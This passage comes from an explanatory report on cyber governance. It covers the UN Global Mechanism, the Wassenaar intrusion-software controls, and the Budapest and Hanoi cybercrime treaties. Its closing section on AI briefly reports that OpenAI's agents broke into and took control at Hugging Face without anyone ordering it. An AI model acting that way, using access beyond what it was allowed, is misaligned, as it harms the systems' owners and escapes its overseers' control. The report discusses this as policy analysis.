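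Neither government has openly sabotaged the other's infrastructure, but fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the norms do, since each side seems to believe that the other is already inside its networks. The norms have been more useful for making accusations, because allies that publicly blame a state for an attack can cite a standard that the state accepted.

### The UN's permanent forum

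The UN now has a permanent forum for these arguments, usually called the Global Mechanism. On 11 July 2025, after four years of talks, a working group of all member states agreed to create it (Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*). It held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Two smaller groups, one on particular threats and one on helping countries build their defences, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

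The old disagreement about binding rules continues in the UN Global Mechanism. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports, while the European Union wanted governments to implement the existing norms (EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026)). Both positions have an obvious weakness, because Russia has ignored the existing voluntary norms, and the norms Western governments want everyone to implement have restrained very little.

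The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security makes decisions by consensus, so any state can block one. In March, delegates couldn't agree on July's agenda. Iran and Russia wanted to change how one item referred to an earlier document, the EU and Canada refused, and the United States reserved its position, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. In July, delegates settled the agendas for 2026 and 2027. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, warned at the closing meeting that consensus couldn't become "an endless negotiation over every word", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

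States can also keep out the people who know most about attacks. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that 92 outside organisations applied to take part and that governments blocked 50 of them. Any one government could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or respond to incidents.

The most promising work is a modest directory of officials whom another country can contact about a cyber incident. Governments have compiled it, and EU Cyber Direct thinks they could turn it into a working tool for crises. Almost every country could use it, including those outside the US-China channel. López also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, which gives her a chance to connect AI governance with the work on cyber operations, though she can't make governments agree on either.

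### The export rule that caught the defenders

Governments have tried to control hacking tools as well as hacking. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and license their export under national laws. The United States, Russia and most of Europe belong to it, but China doesn't. In December 2013, after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, the members added equipment and technology for "intrusion software" to the lists.

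The members defined intrusion software as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

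The definition also covers exploits, the code that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. Explaining to a foreign software maker how an exploit works could count as exporting the technology to develop one, so a researcher might need a licence to report a flaw. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, Google said that it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers were to demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers could fix them.

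The department dropped its proposal, and the United States went back to renegotiate the controls. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. They also narrowed the control on software that operates intrusion tools, so that it covered only software for commanding and controlling them. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

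A rule against AI that finds software flaws could easily repeat the mistake, because it would also cover tools that a bank's security team needs. The 2017 exemptions depend on purpose, which is reasonably clear when a researcher reports a flaw to the company whose product has it, but much less clear when a customer asks a model to examine some code. Governments would do better to regulate who gets access to a strong model, and with what supervision, than to license the model by its abilities. Even a well-written Wassenaar rule would miss Kimi K3, because the arrangement doesn't control software that is already public and the model's developer is in a country outside the group.

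### Two treaties on cybercrime

Cybercrime is a more natural subject for cooperation than espionage, and governments have accepted binding duties on it in two treaties that overlap a good deal.

| | Budapest Convention | Hanoi Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Council of Europe, 2001 | United Nations, 2024, after a Russian proposal |
| What members must outlaw | Breaking into computers, intercepting or damaging data, disrupting systems, online fraud and child abuse material | Mostly the same, plus grooming, sharing intimate images without consent and laundering the proceeds |
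| Evidence they must share | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of the listed crimes, and of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Who has joined | About 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan | 72 signatories at the opening ceremony in October 2025, including China, Russia, Britain and the EU |
| Status | In force since 2004 | Takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification |

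Both treaties require members to be able to preserve and seize computer data, and to keep a contact point open at all hours. China and Russia never joined the Budapest Convention. The United States didn't sign the new one in Hanoi and said it was still reviewing the text. The United States and China therefore have no cybercrime treaty in common, though they signed an agreement on legal assistance in 2000.

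Human-rights groups fought the Hanoi Convention because a government that punishes criticism of its leaders with four years in prison could ask other members for a critic's messages. The treaty lets a member refuse if it has good reason to think the request is about someone's political opinions, religion or ethnicity, and one article states that nothing in the text permits the suppression of human rights. Opponents reply that a friendly government may choose not to refuse, and that the person under investigation may never find out. The Budapest Convention covers even more crimes on paper, so much of the objection is about which governments will make the requests.

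Security researchers also object that members are allowed, but not required, to limit the crime of illegal access to people with dishonest intent. Someone who tests a system in good faith may therefore still risk prosecution, which could discourage people from looking for flaws before AI-assisted criminals find them.

### What AI changes

These agreements rest on the assumption that a person decides to attack. The 2015 accord and the norm on infrastructure cover what a state does or "knowingly" supports, and the cybercrime treaties cover intentional acts. Nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it would probably fall outside all of these agreements. EU Cyber Direct says AI's autonomy will "strain norms written for human-directed conduct". The norms on answering a victim's requests and weighing all the evidence still apply and matter more than before.

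Attacks that nobody ordered strengthen the shared interest, because each government wants to be believed when an attack really was an accident. They also give a dishonest government an excuse for attacks it did order, which Beijing didn't have in 2015.

More capable criminals also affect both governments. Xi may have ordered army units to stop stealing trade secrets, but no leader can order a gang with an open-weight model to stop. American sanctions that frightened state-owned companies won't frighten the gang either. Washington and Beijing therefore have more reason to exchange evidence and make arrests. But FireEye already found it hard to tell government hackers from contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers. If volunteers can do what once took a military unit, a government that wants to hide behind them will have more to choose from.

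Speed does the most to weaken restraint. A Council of Europe review in 2014 found that governments typically took six months to two years to answer a formal request for evidence. OpenAI's agents needed only hours to take control at Hugging Face. That speed is a good reason to have contact points that someone answers. But it also encourages armed forces to break into a rival's networks before a crisis, as Volt Typhoon did, and to let automated defences strike back without waiting for an official's approval. If defenders use AI to find and close flaws faster, a state's hidden access to a rival's networks may not last, and in a crisis its generals will be tempted to use that access while they still have it.
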